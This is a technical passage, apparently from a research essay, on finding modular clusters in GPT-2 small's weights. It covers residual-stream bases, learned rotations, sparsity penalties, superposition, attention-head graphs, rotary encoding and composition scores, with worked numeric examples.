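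For a single input, the singular vectors give the sparsest possible interactions, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that this holds across a whole dataset. The singular vectors depend only on how strongly the next layer as a whole responds to a direction, not on which of its features respond. In the example with s and t, if the next layer reads both signals linearly and equally strongly, the new axes are again s + t and s − t.

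The method had some success on small models. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the full model's. A single direction in the final layer separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the full model did. In transformers that add numbers modulo 113, the modules sometimes matched the frequencies the models use in their calculation, but not reliably.

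On GPT-2 small, the new basis was hardly better than PCA. In both bases, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1. The first four directions tracked the position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers found no evidence of modularity. Computing the gradients alone took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU, so recalculating the basis throughout training would be impractical even for a model this small.

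Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the failure occurred because they assumed the model has no more features than dimensions. The result is also consistent with GPT-2 small lacking separate modules, or with the method having missed a better basis.

### Learning the rotation

A more direct approach is to search for the rotation with the best clusterability score. After folding the normalization gains into the read matrices, the problem is

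minimize over R: Σ over read matrices (1 − C(WRᵀ)) + Σ over write matrices (1 − C(RW))

subject to RᵀR = I

All layers share the same R. For GPT-2 small, R has 294,528 angles, but with four equal clusters only 221,184 of them affect C, because rotating the axes inside a cluster does not change it. The search therefore has to find four perpendicular subspaces of 192 dimensions each.

The problem becomes simpler if each neuron already has a cluster. Every neuron has a read vector and a write vector in the stream. For each cluster i, add up vvᵀ over the vectors v of its neurons, dividing each term by the total squared weight of the matrix that v comes from. Call the result Aᵢ. If Pᵢ is the matrix that keeps the coordinates of cluster i and sets the rest to zero, the sum of all the C scores is

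Σᵢ tr(Pᵢ R Aᵢ Rᵀ)

With two clusters, one eigendecomposition gives the exact solution. The first cluster gets the 384 eigenvectors of A₁ − A₂ with the largest eigenvalues, and the second gets the rest. These 384 are the directions that the first cluster's neurons use more than the second's. In the example with s and t, this recovers the original axes however correlated the signals are. We can then move neurons to the clusters whose directions they use most, solve for R again, and repeat. If both steps are exact, neither can lower the score, but the process may stop before reaching the best solution.

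With more than two clusters, we can adapt the compression method from *ProcrustesGPT* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2025), which searches for rotations that make weight matrices easier to approximate with a chosen structure, such as a sum of Kronecker products. The method alternates between finding the structured matrix closest to the rotated weights and finding the rotation that brings the weights closest to that matrix.

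For clusterability, the structure is a block-diagonal matrix, so the first step sets the weights between clusters to zero. The second step is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Let X be the matrix whose rows are all the read and write vectors, scaled so that each weight matrix counts equally, and let T be the block-diagonal target. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀT is UDVᵀ, the best rotation is UVᵀ, which is orthogonal by construction and needs no correction. Grishina and colleagues use a different rotation for each layer, but here all layers share one rotation, so X has to include the vectors from every layer.

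When the rotation has to change during training, the Cayley transform, which Bento and Seabra use, keeps it orthogonal. Grishina and colleagues also use this transform, for a version of the problem with no exact solution. In *KurTail*, Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues also learn rotations, by optimizing kurtosis. They aim to spread large values across the coordinates, whereas a search for clusters would concentrate weight in blocks.

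How much structure the search finds in random weights depends on how many vectors share the rotation. For Gaussian weights and two clusters with randomly chosen neurons, random-matrix theory gives a best C of about

0.5 + 0.42√(768/N)

where N is the number of read and write vectors. For one MLP input matrix of GPT-2 small, N is 3,072 and the best C is about 0.71, although there is nothing to find. For all 24 MLP matrices together, N is 73,728 and the best C is only 0.54. Requiring one rotation for the whole model therefore removes most of the false improvement, though choosing the neurons' clusters as well would raise both figures.

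### Penalties that pull features onto the axes

In a model trained from scratch, the penalty can determine the basis. Before training, no rotation of the random weights is better than any other, so training can place features wherever the penalty is lowest. This works only if the penalty depends on the choice of axes. For example, a neuron that reads one coordinate with weight 1 has a total absolute weight of 1. If its input direction lies halfway between two axes, it needs two weights of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore favors features that lie on axes, while weight decay penalizes both directions equally.

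Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalizes absolute weight and distance, has this effect. In a network that did modular addition, the rings that represented the numbers lined up with individual coordinates, so they were visible without a change of basis. A penalty based on C is less strict. It pulls features into their cluster's block of coordinates but doesn't align them with single axes within it.

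The OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each optimizer step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. With so few connections, a neuron can read from or write to only a few residual coordinates, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many of them.

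To see whether this worked, they chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks had only 12 nodes and 9 edges. In another circuit, a single residual coordinate recorded how deeply a list was nested.

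Later work supports the claim that the individual parts are meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites a replication by Drori in which the small circuits were sometimes unfaithful to the model's computation.

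Two tasks can each have a small circuit and still share most of it, so small circuits do not guarantee separate clusters, and average circuit size does not measure the overlap. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the task used 9. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work. The method also requires 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model with similar ability. A clusterability penalty should require less because it does not penalize connections inside each cluster, but no one appears to have compared the two.

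A pretrained model has already learned its features, so it is probably best to find a rotation first, build it into the weights, and then fine-tune with fixed blocks. Golechha and colleagues kept the stored basis, so their results on GPT-2 small may overstate how much a split has to hurt performance.

### Learned features as nodes

All the options so far give GPT-2 small at most 768 directions at each depth. Many researchers think language models represent far more features than this by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. It works because most features are inactive at any moment, so they rarely interfere with each other.

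Researchers use dictionary learning to try to recover these features. They train a second network to represent each of the model's activations with a few directions from a large set. The features can then be the nodes of the graph, and the edge between two features is the virtual weight between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

Turner and colleagues built such a graph for a one-layer transformer with 1,024 MLP neurons and no normalization. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP using sparse features. With the tokens and positions included, 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights. At the same ratio of features to neurons, GPT-2 small would have 147,456 MLP features and about 10 billion edges between layers, 16 times as many as a virtual-weight graph of its neurons.

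Many of these edges are misleading. Features in superposition overlap, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of others. This creates interference weights, which are virtual weights that do nothing useful or make predictions worse. In one example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

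Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effect on the output probabilities, which they call effectiveness, because size doesn't separate the useful weights from the interference. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number of parameters, made the model much worse.

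The researchers also estimated whether individual weights help by checking how the loss changes without each one. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. At that rate, a one-layer model has tens of millions of useful edges, so interference is not the only reason the graph is dense. They suspect that a better basis would make it sparser.

A clusterability penalty on features would have another problem, because the graph depends on the learned dictionary as well as the model. The features have to be relearned as the model's weights change, and training could lower the penalty by changing the dictionary instead of the model. Feature graphs are therefore better suited to measuring a finished model than to training a modular one.

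### Why superposition may leave no clean split

Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, and a separate neuron reads each feature. If we put one neuron in the first cluster and the other two in the second, the best rotation gives a C of 0.83. A perfect score would require the first neuron's direction to be perpendicular to the other two, and no rotation can achieve this because rotating the stream doesn't change the angles between directions.

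More generally, the squared dot products among n unit vectors in d dimensions add up to at least n²/d, counting each vector with itself. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the overlaps between different features have at least nine times the total squared weight of the features' connections to themselves. No basis can remove this interference, but if the model kept each cluster's features in their own subspace, all the overlap would fall inside clusters and C could still be 1. If the overlap were spread evenly over four clusters, C would be about 0.33.

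Ordinary training probably favors overlap between clusters. Interference does harm only when the features involved are active, and the features of one capability tend to be active together, so a feature used in legal text can overlap more safely with one used in computer code than with another legal feature.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reports signs of interference weights in a small network with two sets of 100 features. On every input, two features from one set were active and none from the other. After training, the virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. A weight graph of this network would show strong connections between the two sets, even though features from different sets are never active together.

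In another of their experiments, a network with only 16 dimensions had to imitate a larger one whose 128 features formed eight disconnected blocks. Interference weights and real weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could recover the blocks cleanly.

If language models work this way, a pretrained model may have no rotation that gives a clean split, even if its capabilities are separate in use. Switching off one set's features in the first experiment would leave the other set's results intact, while deleting residual directions could damage both. A low C in every basis is therefore evidence that the capabilities share the stream, but not that they depend on each other. Giving less weight to edges between features that are rarely active together would help distinguish sharing from dependence, but the graph would then depend on the text.

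A clusterability penalty can push a model to keep the overlap within clusters, but each cluster then has to fit features that are often active together into fewer dimensions. The loss will rise unless the model drops some features or the stream becomes wider. A stream of 3,072 coordinates split evenly into four clusters would give each cluster 768 dimensions, as many as the whole residual stream of GPT-2 small.

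## Attention in a neuron-level graph

Whichever basis we choose for the stream, attention heads don't fit a graph of weighted sums, because they multiply signals together. At position i, a head in GPT-2 small adds this to the stream:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ)/8

The 8 is the square root of the head's width. The score is the product of two reads, the query and the key, and the resulting share multiplies a third read, the value. If the query is zero, the keys have no effect, however large their weights are. The head's effect therefore depends on at least three coordinates at once, while an edge joins only two nodes.

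The three-way product has a simple form. Elhage and colleagues suggest running an attention-only model once to record where each head attends, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens, so W_OV behaves like ordinary weights. They found that a head in a one-layer model can't represent arbitrary combinations of three tokens. If it makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because it stores where to attend separately from what to copy. Two graphs with ordinary edges can therefore hold all of a head's weights, but they don't record that one multiplies the other.

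### One node for each head dimension

The most literal graph uses the head's internal dimensions as nodes. Lim and colleagues connect every input coordinate to every internal dimension with three parallel edges, one each for the query, key and value weights. A second set of edges, for the output weights, connects the internal dimensions back to the residual stream. Dayan and colleagues build on the same graphs and apply their method to several kinds of network, including vision transformers.

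A metanetwork can read parallel edges separately, or as a list of numbers on one edge. *Meta Pruning via Graph Metanetworks* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) stores a convolution filter as such a list, so that the graph can be edited and converted back into a network that is easier to prune. Clustering needs one non-negative number for each pair of nodes, so we would have to merge the three weights, for example by adding their squares.

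Merging query, key and value dimensions that share an index creates a false link between the value dimension and the other two. The dot product multiplies query dimension 5 by key dimension 5, but value dimension 5 has no special relation to either. We can renumber a head's value dimensions, along with its output weights, without changing the model. In the merged graph, however, renumbering attaches different value weights to each node, which can change the n-cut.

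Wolanowsky and colleagues criticize the shared nodes for this reason. In one version of their graph, GMT-P, each head has separate nodes for its query-key dimensions and its value-output dimensions, 64 of each in GPT-2 small. Each head also has its own copy of the stream. Query edges run from the main stream to the query-key nodes, and key edges run from those nodes to the copy. Value edges run from the copy to the value-output nodes, and output edges run from those nodes back to the main stream. Coupling edges connect the copy to the main stream, as the identity edges connect the stream between layers. A clustering graph can again leave out the coupling edges by keeping all copies of a coordinate in one cluster.

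The better structure improves metanetworks' predictions. In one test, metanetworks estimated how much of a small language model's training text came from Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. The error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.170 with the older graph and 0.124 with GMT-P.

### How a penalty can exploit these edges

Separate nodes fix the numbering problem, but the edges still depend on the head's query-key basis. Training can therefore lower a penalty on those edges by changing the basis with an invertible matrix M, without changing the attention scores.

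M can replace the head's query dimensions with any independent combinations of them. Training could find the combination that reads most heavily from one cluster, then scale it up until it dominates the query matrix. For random Gaussian weights and four equal clusters, random-matrix theory predicts that about 53% of this combination's squared weight lies in that cluster. A different combination can dominate the key matrix at the same time. C can therefore rise from 0.25 to about 0.53 for both matrices, even though the head has no structure and its function never changes.

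Even rescaling a whole head can inflate the score. Suppose we stack two heads' query weights into one matrix and their key weights into another. The first head has a C of 0.9 for queries and 0.3 for keys, the second has the reverse, and all four weight matrices have the same total squared weight. Each stacked matrix then has a C of 0.6. If we multiply the first head's queries by 10 and divide its keys by 10, the C of each stacked matrix rises to 0.89.

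*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that such a rescaling changes the query and key gradients in opposite directions. Building the graph from training gradients, as Golechha and colleagues did for some of their clusters, would not avoid the problem.

### Edges between residual coordinates

The second option leaves out the head's internal dimensions and connects residual coordinates directly. An entry of W_QK = W_QᵀW_K gives how strongly a coordinate at the attending position and a coordinate at the attended position jointly affect the attention score. An entry of W_OV = W_O W_V gives how much of a source coordinate the head writes to a destination coordinate. Theus and colleagues use these two products as the standard description of a head because changes of basis inside the head leave both unchanged.

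| Graph of GPT-2 small's attention layers | Nodes inside heads | Weighted edges |
|---|---|---|
| Shared internal dimensions, parallel edges | 9,216 | 28,311,552 |
| Separate query-key and value-output dimensions | 18,432 | 28,311,552 |
| Products | 0 | 169,869,312 |

The products have six times as many edges as there are attention weights. Wolanowsky and colleagues tested a product version of their graph, GMT-GL, on models of up to 5 million parameters. In one experiment, they limited training to 130 epochs instead of the usual 400 because the graphs were so large.

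GMT-GL was as accurate as GMT-P at identifying the training text, and slightly better at detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned (86.1% against 84.8%). The products therefore seem to keep the useful information. The near tie doesn't show that penalizing the separate matrices is safe, because those models' training didn't reward changing the weights to a better-scoring form of the same function.

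GMT-GL also adds a node for each head, connected to every coordinate in that head's copy of the stream. Without these nodes, the graph would allow a reordering that swaps coordinate 5 between two heads but leaves coordinate 6 in place, which is not a valid change to the model. Head nodes would be harmful in a graph used for clustering because each would link the coordinates of every cluster through a single hub.

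### Computing the score without forming the products

As with virtual weights, fixed clusters and squared edge weights let us compute the score without forming the large matrices, which here are 768 × 768. Let Q_A be the columns of W_Q that read the coordinates in cluster A, and K_B the columns of W_K that read those in cluster B. With four equal clusters, each is a 64 × 192 matrix. The block of W_QK that joins A to B is Q_AᵀK_B, and its squared norm is

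‖Q_AᵀK_B‖² = tr(K_BᵀQ_A Q_AᵀK_B) = tr(Q_A Q_Aᵀ · K_B K_Bᵀ)

The first step writes the sum of squares as a trace, and the second moves K_Bᵀ from the front to the back, which doesn't change the trace. The Gram matrices Q_A Q_Aᵀ and K_B K_Bᵀ hold the dot products between the rows of Q_A and between the rows of K_B, and both are only 64 × 64. The trace of their product is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For W_OV, the corresponding matrices are O_AᵀO_A and V_B V_Bᵀ, where O_A contains the rows of W_O that write to A, and V_B contains the columns of W_V that read B.

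With four clusters, eight Gram matrices give all 16 blocks of a product. This takes about a sixth of the arithmetic needed to form the product, and a training program stores 32,768 numbers instead of 589,824. Computing a penalty on both products of all 144 heads, including its gradients, would take about as much arithmetic as training on 20 extra tokens per step.

In a small example, a head has two internal dimensions, and clusters A and B have one coordinate each. The coordinate in A has query weights (1, 2), and the one in B has key weights (3, −1). The entry of W_QK is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The Gram matrices are [[1, 2], [2, 4]] and [[9, −3], [−3, 1]]. Multiplying their corresponding entries and summing gives 9 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 1, which equals the square of the W_QK entry. A graph with the internal dimensions as nodes would show two strong paths between these coordinates, although their effects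 mostly cancel.

When Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly one head feeds another, their software reordered the matrices inside a norm to save time. This reordering is valid for traces and eigenvalues, but it can change a norm. In the example, Q_AᵀK_B is the number 1, but K_B Q_Aᵀ is a 2 × 2 matrix with a squared norm of 50. After correcting the error, they found more connections between heads than their original diagram had shown.

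### A head that copies within one cluster and takes its keys from another

A head can depend on other clusters even when its output-value graph has no edges between clusters. Suppose a head with one internal dimension reads a stream with three coordinates. Cluster A contains a, which holds the content to copy, and u, which is 1 at every position. Cluster B contains b, which marks certain tokens. The only nonzero entry of W_OV copies a to a with weight 1. The only nonzero entry of W_QK joins u in the query to b in the key with weight 3, so each token's score is 3b.

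The text has three tokens, for which a is 2, −2 and 0. The table shows what the head copies into cluster A at the third token.

| Values of b | Attention shares | Copied value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.73 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.05, 0.91, 0.05 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0 (cluster B off) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |

C is 1 for the output-value matrix, yet B determines which content A receives, and switching B off removes the signal entirely. This dependence is visible in the query-key matrix, for which C is 0.

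Real models have heads that could work this way. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. An induction head finds the right place using keys that a head in an earlier layer wrote. If that earlier head writes to B while the copied content stays in A, the induction head has the same division as the example.

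Scoring both products still misses some dependence. If we move u to cluster B, the query and key coordinates are in the same cluster, so C is 1 for both matrices. The head behaves as before, and B now controls A's attention completely. A similar problem arises when a head copies A to A and B to B, with query-key weights that also stay within each cluster. Both products are block-diagonal, but the head adds the two clusters' scores before the softmax and uses one attention pattern for both, so each cluster affects the other's attention.

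Assigning every head to a home cluster solves both problems. A weight then counts as internal only if both its coordinates are in the head's home cluster. For a head with home cluster A, the query-key score is ‖Q_AᵀK_A‖²/‖W_QK‖², which the Gram matrices already provide. With four equal clusters, the chance level falls from 1/4 to 1/16, because only one of the 16 blocks counts as internal instead of four. In a finished model, the natural home is the cluster with the highest combined score, and the baseline should choose home clusters the same way.

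### Weighing query-key edges against output-value edges

The two products have different units. W_OV changes the stream directly, while W_QK changes scores that pass through a softmax. Adding the same constant to all the scores does not change the softmax's output, so a key coordinate with the same value at every position has no effect, however large its weights. Elhage and colleagues add that query-key weights are not comparable between different queries and that there is no clear way to normalize them.

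Biases need more care here than in an MLP graph. With biases b_Q and b_K, and leaving out the division by 8, the score is

xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + b_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ + terms that are the same for every j

The key bias appears only in the last group, so it never affects the attention pattern, but the query bias does because it multiplies the keys. In the example, if a query bias of 3 replaced u, W_QK would be zero and the head would still attend to the tokens that b marks. Filan and colleagues could leave biases out because each belonged to a single neuron, but a graph of GPT-2's attention should include a constant node, with b_QᵀW_K as its edges to the key coordinates. An edge from this node counts as internal if the key coordinate is in the head's home cluster.

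The softmax also saturates. When a head attends over two tokens whose scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring token gets 99.3% of the attention. Doubling W_QK quadruples its squared weights but raises this share only to 99.995%, whereas doubling W_OV doubles the head's output. Large query-key weights can therefore exaggerate a head's dependence on another cluster.

Gradients have the opposite fault. At a gap of 5, the share is 38 times less sensitive to a small change in the scores than at a gap of 0, so a gradient-based graph would show almost no connection. But removing the connection would cut the share from 99.3% to 50%. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient methods could therefore miss the keys of a confident induction head.

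Adding the squared weights of both products lets the larger one dominate. Theus and colleagues add squared differences in the two products with equal weight, but they do this to match heads between models. In a clusterability score, this would make the result depend on an arbitrary scale. The pooled C in the example is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. If the model normalizes the stream before every read, multiplying the embeddings and everything the layers write by 10 leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged. But W_OV becomes ten times as large, and the pooled C rises to 100/109, or about 0.92.

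It is better to divide each product by its own total and report two scores per head. Averaging the two scores would hide a failure, since the example would get 0.5 even though A depends on B for all its attention. A weakness of separate scores is that the tiny query-key weights of a head that attends almost evenly to all tokens count as much as those of a head that attends sharply.

A penalty still needs a coefficient for each product. One way to choose the coefficients is to delete the query-key weights between clusters, restore them, delete the output-value weights between clusters, and compare the increases in loss. The product whose deletion increases the loss more probably accounts for more of the dependence between clusters. This test requires running the model on text, but only occasionally, so the penalty itself can still use only the weights.

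### Heads that share keys and values

Grouped-query attention ties several heads to the same cluster. Suppose two query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, and we want the first head to work only in A and the second only in B. The part of the first head's W_OV that reads from B is its W_O times the columns of W_V that read from B. If W_O uses all the value dimensions, this product is zero only when those columns are zero. By the same argument, keeping the second head out of A requires the columns that read from A to be zero, so neither head can copy anything.

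The heads could avoid this by dividing the internal dimensions between them, but each would then have only half its width. Assigning the whole group to one cluster is simpler. A layer with 32 query heads in groups of four then has eight units to assign instead of 32, or two per cluster if there are four clusters.

*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) likewise treats each group as a unit when aligning two models, fitting one rotation to all the group's query heads and their shared key head. For the clusterability score, the shared key and value Gram matrices need to be computed only once per group. The key weights still count separately in each query head's product, which is correct because they affect every attention pattern in the group.

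### Rotary encoding

With rotary encoding, a head's query-key matrix depends on the distance τ between tokens. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) write this matrix as W_QᵀR_τW_K, where R_τ is a rotation. W_QᵀW_K alone describes only a token's attention to itself, where τ = 0. In the usual setup, the fastest pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token, so an edge through that pair that raises the score at distance 0 lowers it by almost as much at distance 3.

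We can instead average the squared weights over distances. If the pairs all turn at different rates and the distances are long enough, the terms that mix different pairs average out, which leaves

average ‖Q_AᵀR_τK_B‖² = ½ Σₚ ‖Q_A,ₚ‖² ‖K_B,ₚ‖²

where p runs over the pairs, Q_A,ₚ holds the two rows of Q_A that belong to pair p, and K_B,ₚ the matching rows of K_B. A head with 64 dimensions needs just 32 numbers per cluster for the queries and 32 for the keys. The formula is less accurate for slow pairs. With the usual base of 10,000, the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a turn, so for shorter texts we have to average over the distances that actually occur.

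Rotary encoding also makes the head's pairs reasonable nodes. Tran and colleagues prove that the only changes of basis it leaves for the query and key weights are rotating and rescaling each pair. The weight of the edge between a coordinate and a pair can be the length of the vector formed by the two weights that join them, which rotation doesn't change. Giving each pair's query and key weights the same norm removes the freedom to rescale. The exception is a model that rotates several pairs at the same rate, because those pairs can then mix with each other, as Yao and colleagues note.

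This leaves much less room to exploit a penalty on the separate matrices. If both members of each pair share a cluster, scaling up the best pair in a random head would raise C from 0.25 to only about 0.28, compared with 0.53 without rotary encoding. Bento and Seabra found the remaining rotations too limited to help remove outliers and left those rotations out of their method.

Rotary models may also be easier to split. GPT-2 adds each token's position to the residual stream, so a head that attends to the previous token has to read position coordinates. If those coordinates belong to one cluster, previous-token heads in every other cluster need query-key edges to it. With rotary encoding, a head can select the previous token through the rotation, without reading position from another cluster.

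## Graphs whose nodes are whole heads and MLPs

We can make each whole head a single node instead of choosing nodes inside it. GPT-2 small then has 144 head nodes and 12 MLP nodes, plus an input node for the embeddings and an output node for the unembedding. Edges run from each component to every component that reads the stream after it. A head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so it can have three edges from the same earlier component.

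| Connection in GPT-2 small | Pairs | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Head to head in a later layer | 9,504 | 28,512 |
| MLP to head in a later layer | 792 | 2,376 |
| Head to MLP in the same or a later layer | 936 | 936 |
| MLP to MLP in a later layer | 66 | 66 |
| Input to heads, MLPs and output | 157 | 445 |
| Heads and MLPs to output | 156 | 156 |
| Total | 11,611 | 32,491 |

The 9,504 pairs of heads come from 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges connect them. The whole graph has about 19,000 times fewer edges than the virtual-weight graph of the MLP neurons.

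### Composition scores

Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly an earlier head (1) feeds each input of a later head (2) with three composition scores:

query score = ‖W_QK(2)ᵀ W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

key score = ‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

value score = ‖W_OV(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_OV(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The query score includes a transpose because the query's stream vector multiplies W_QK from the left and the key's multiplies it from the right.

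For a small example, take a stream with two coordinates and heads with one internal dimension. The earlier head copies the first coordinate into the second with weight 2. The later head's query reads only the first coordinate, its key reads the two coordinates with weights 3 and 4, and its value reads both with weight 1 and writes to the first. The matrices are

W_OV(1) = [[0, 0], [2, 0]], W_QK(2) = [[3, 4], [0, 0]], W_OV(2) = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]

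The product for the key score has a single nonzero entry, 4 × 2 = 8, so the score is 8/(5 × 2) = 0.8. The value score is 2/(√2 × 2), or about 0.71, and the query score is 0.

Even unrelated heads overlap by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. In the example, that average is 0.64, which leaves 0.16 for the key and 0.07 for the value. In GPT-2 small, the average is about 1/√768, or 0.036. Some corrected scores are negative, and we have to set these to zero before computing an n-cut.

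The scores can be low even for closely connected heads. If a later head reads exactly the 64 directions that an earlier one writes, all equally strongly, the score is only 1/√64 = 0.125, because a score of 1 requires both heads to put all their weight on a single shared direction.

### What the coarse graph gains

Composition scores don't change under the transformations that cause trouble for finer graphs. Rotating the residual stream turns W_QK W_OV into R W_QK W_OV Rᵀ, which has the same norm. Changing the basis inside a head leaves W_QK and W_OV unchanged. Multiplying a head's W_OV by any nonzero number doesn't affect its scores, because the norm in the denominator changes by the same factor as the numerator.

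Unlike the copied-stream graph, this graph also doesn't favor slicing by depth. If all pairs of heads in different layers had equal scores, four clusters with three heads from every layer would keep 25% of the edge weight inside clusters, while four slices of three layers each would keep 18%.

A laptop can compute all the eigenvectors for spectral clustering almost instantly. There are more than 10⁹² ways to split 156 components into four clusters, so we can't try them all, but we can run thousands of searches from different starting points and keep the best result.

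The same speed makes a good baseline practical to compute. *A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on borrowing graph methods from neuroscience, argues that a baseline for a transformer graph should preserve the architecture and the order of the layers. One way is to give every head its own random rotation of the stream. This keeps each head's strengths and its place in the model but removes any alignment between heads.

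### Two thirds of the weights in twelve nodes

The 12 MLP nodes contain 56.6 million of the 84.9 million weights in GPT-2 small's layers, and each node must go whole into one cluster. With four clusters, each cluster gets three MLPs on average and has none in the other nine layers. Leaving the MLPs out of the clustering is no better, because heads in different clusters can then affect each other through them. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs. Attention layers hold about a third of a full model's weights, but they warn that the part we can understand by studying attention alone is probably smaller, because many heads interact with the MLPs.

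Composition scores also give little information about an undivided MLP. We can score a head's connection to an MLP as ‖W_in W_OV‖/(‖W_in‖ ‖W_OV‖). But an MLP has 3,072 neurons reading 768 coordinates, so it can read every direction in the stream. If it reads them all about equally strongly, every head scores about 0.036, the random level, regardless of what the head writes.

The remedy is to group the neurons first. A group of 128 neurons has 196,608 weights, the same number as one head. Dividing each MLP into 24 such groups gives 288 MLP nodes, or 432 nodes with the heads, which is still a small graph. However, the result depends on the grouping. If a group mixes neurons from two capabilities, later clustering cannot separate them. The groups could come from clustering each MLP's own weight graph, but that again requires choosing a basis for the stream. They could also come from the neurons'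 virtual weights to the heads, which do not depend on the basis.

Heads may need dividing too, because a head that serves several capabilities adds to the cut whichever cluster we put it in. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) measured whether each head helps or hinders a model on a set of tasks. Across all tasks, 84% of heads mattered in at least one random seed, but only a small fraction mattered consistently. The paper suggests that heads take part in overlapping groups and may have no fixed role.

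The nodes also do not all match from one training run to the next. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained the same architectures from different random seeds and matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer of the other models. In an eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity between matched attention patterns was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Comparing the clusters of two such models would therefore be least reliable in the middle layers. Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made the heads considerably more stable.

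### What a composition score leaves out

Dividing by the norms hides how much a head writes. If one head writes ten times as much as another in the same directions, both get the same scores, although the first probably has far more influence on later layers.

The score also ignores normalization layers. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that virtual weights are exact only in models without these layers.

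Like other weight graphs, a composition graph includes connections that the model hardly uses. An earlier head may have a large output-value matrix but attend mostly to the first token, from which it copies almost nothing.

### Evidence that the scores track real connections

The best test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it has to continue with the other. Earlier research traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 heads. The circuit includes inhibition heads, which stop later "mover" heads from attending to the repeated name and copying it.

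In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) checked whether composition scores reveal these known connections. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than a randomly chosen pair.

The scores improved greatly when Merullo and colleagues split each head with a singular value decomposition, which expresses W_OV as a sum of 64 components that each read one direction and write one direction. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's components when paired with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component.

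Splitting heads into components makes a shared direction easier to detect. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally strongly, share one of them, and otherwise overlap at random. The shared direction raises their composition score only from 0.036 to 0.039, which is easy to miss among the other overlaps of trained heads. But the component that writes to the shared direction has a score of 0.125, more than three times the random level.

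Merullo and colleagues then deleted individual components and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. It fell to 0.04 when they kept only each head's largest component, regardless of its score.

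These results support the decomposed scores, with two reservations. The method found no outstanding component for the one key connection examined, between a previous-token head and an induction head. Also, components with high scores did not always play a role in this task. Among the newly identified components, one in head 8.3 has the strongest connection to head 9.9, but deleting it changed the difference by less than 0.01. It may serve another behaviour, in which case the edge would be real but irrelevant to this task.

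*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives more favourable evidence for key scores without any decomposition. Heads with an induction head's attention pattern had stronger key scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did (p ≤ 0.0083 in every test). The scores can therefore detect a difference between groups of heads even if they are too noisy to identify a particular pair.

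Neither study tests whether the scores rank all 28,512 head-to-head edges by their causal effect. Until that is tested, a clean split in a composition graph is weak evidence that the clusters are independent. Components look like better writing nodes than whole heads. GPT-2 small would have 9,216 of them and about 1.8 million scores. Components keep most of the graph's advantages because rotating the stream only rotates their directions, although they become ambiguous when two singular values are equal.

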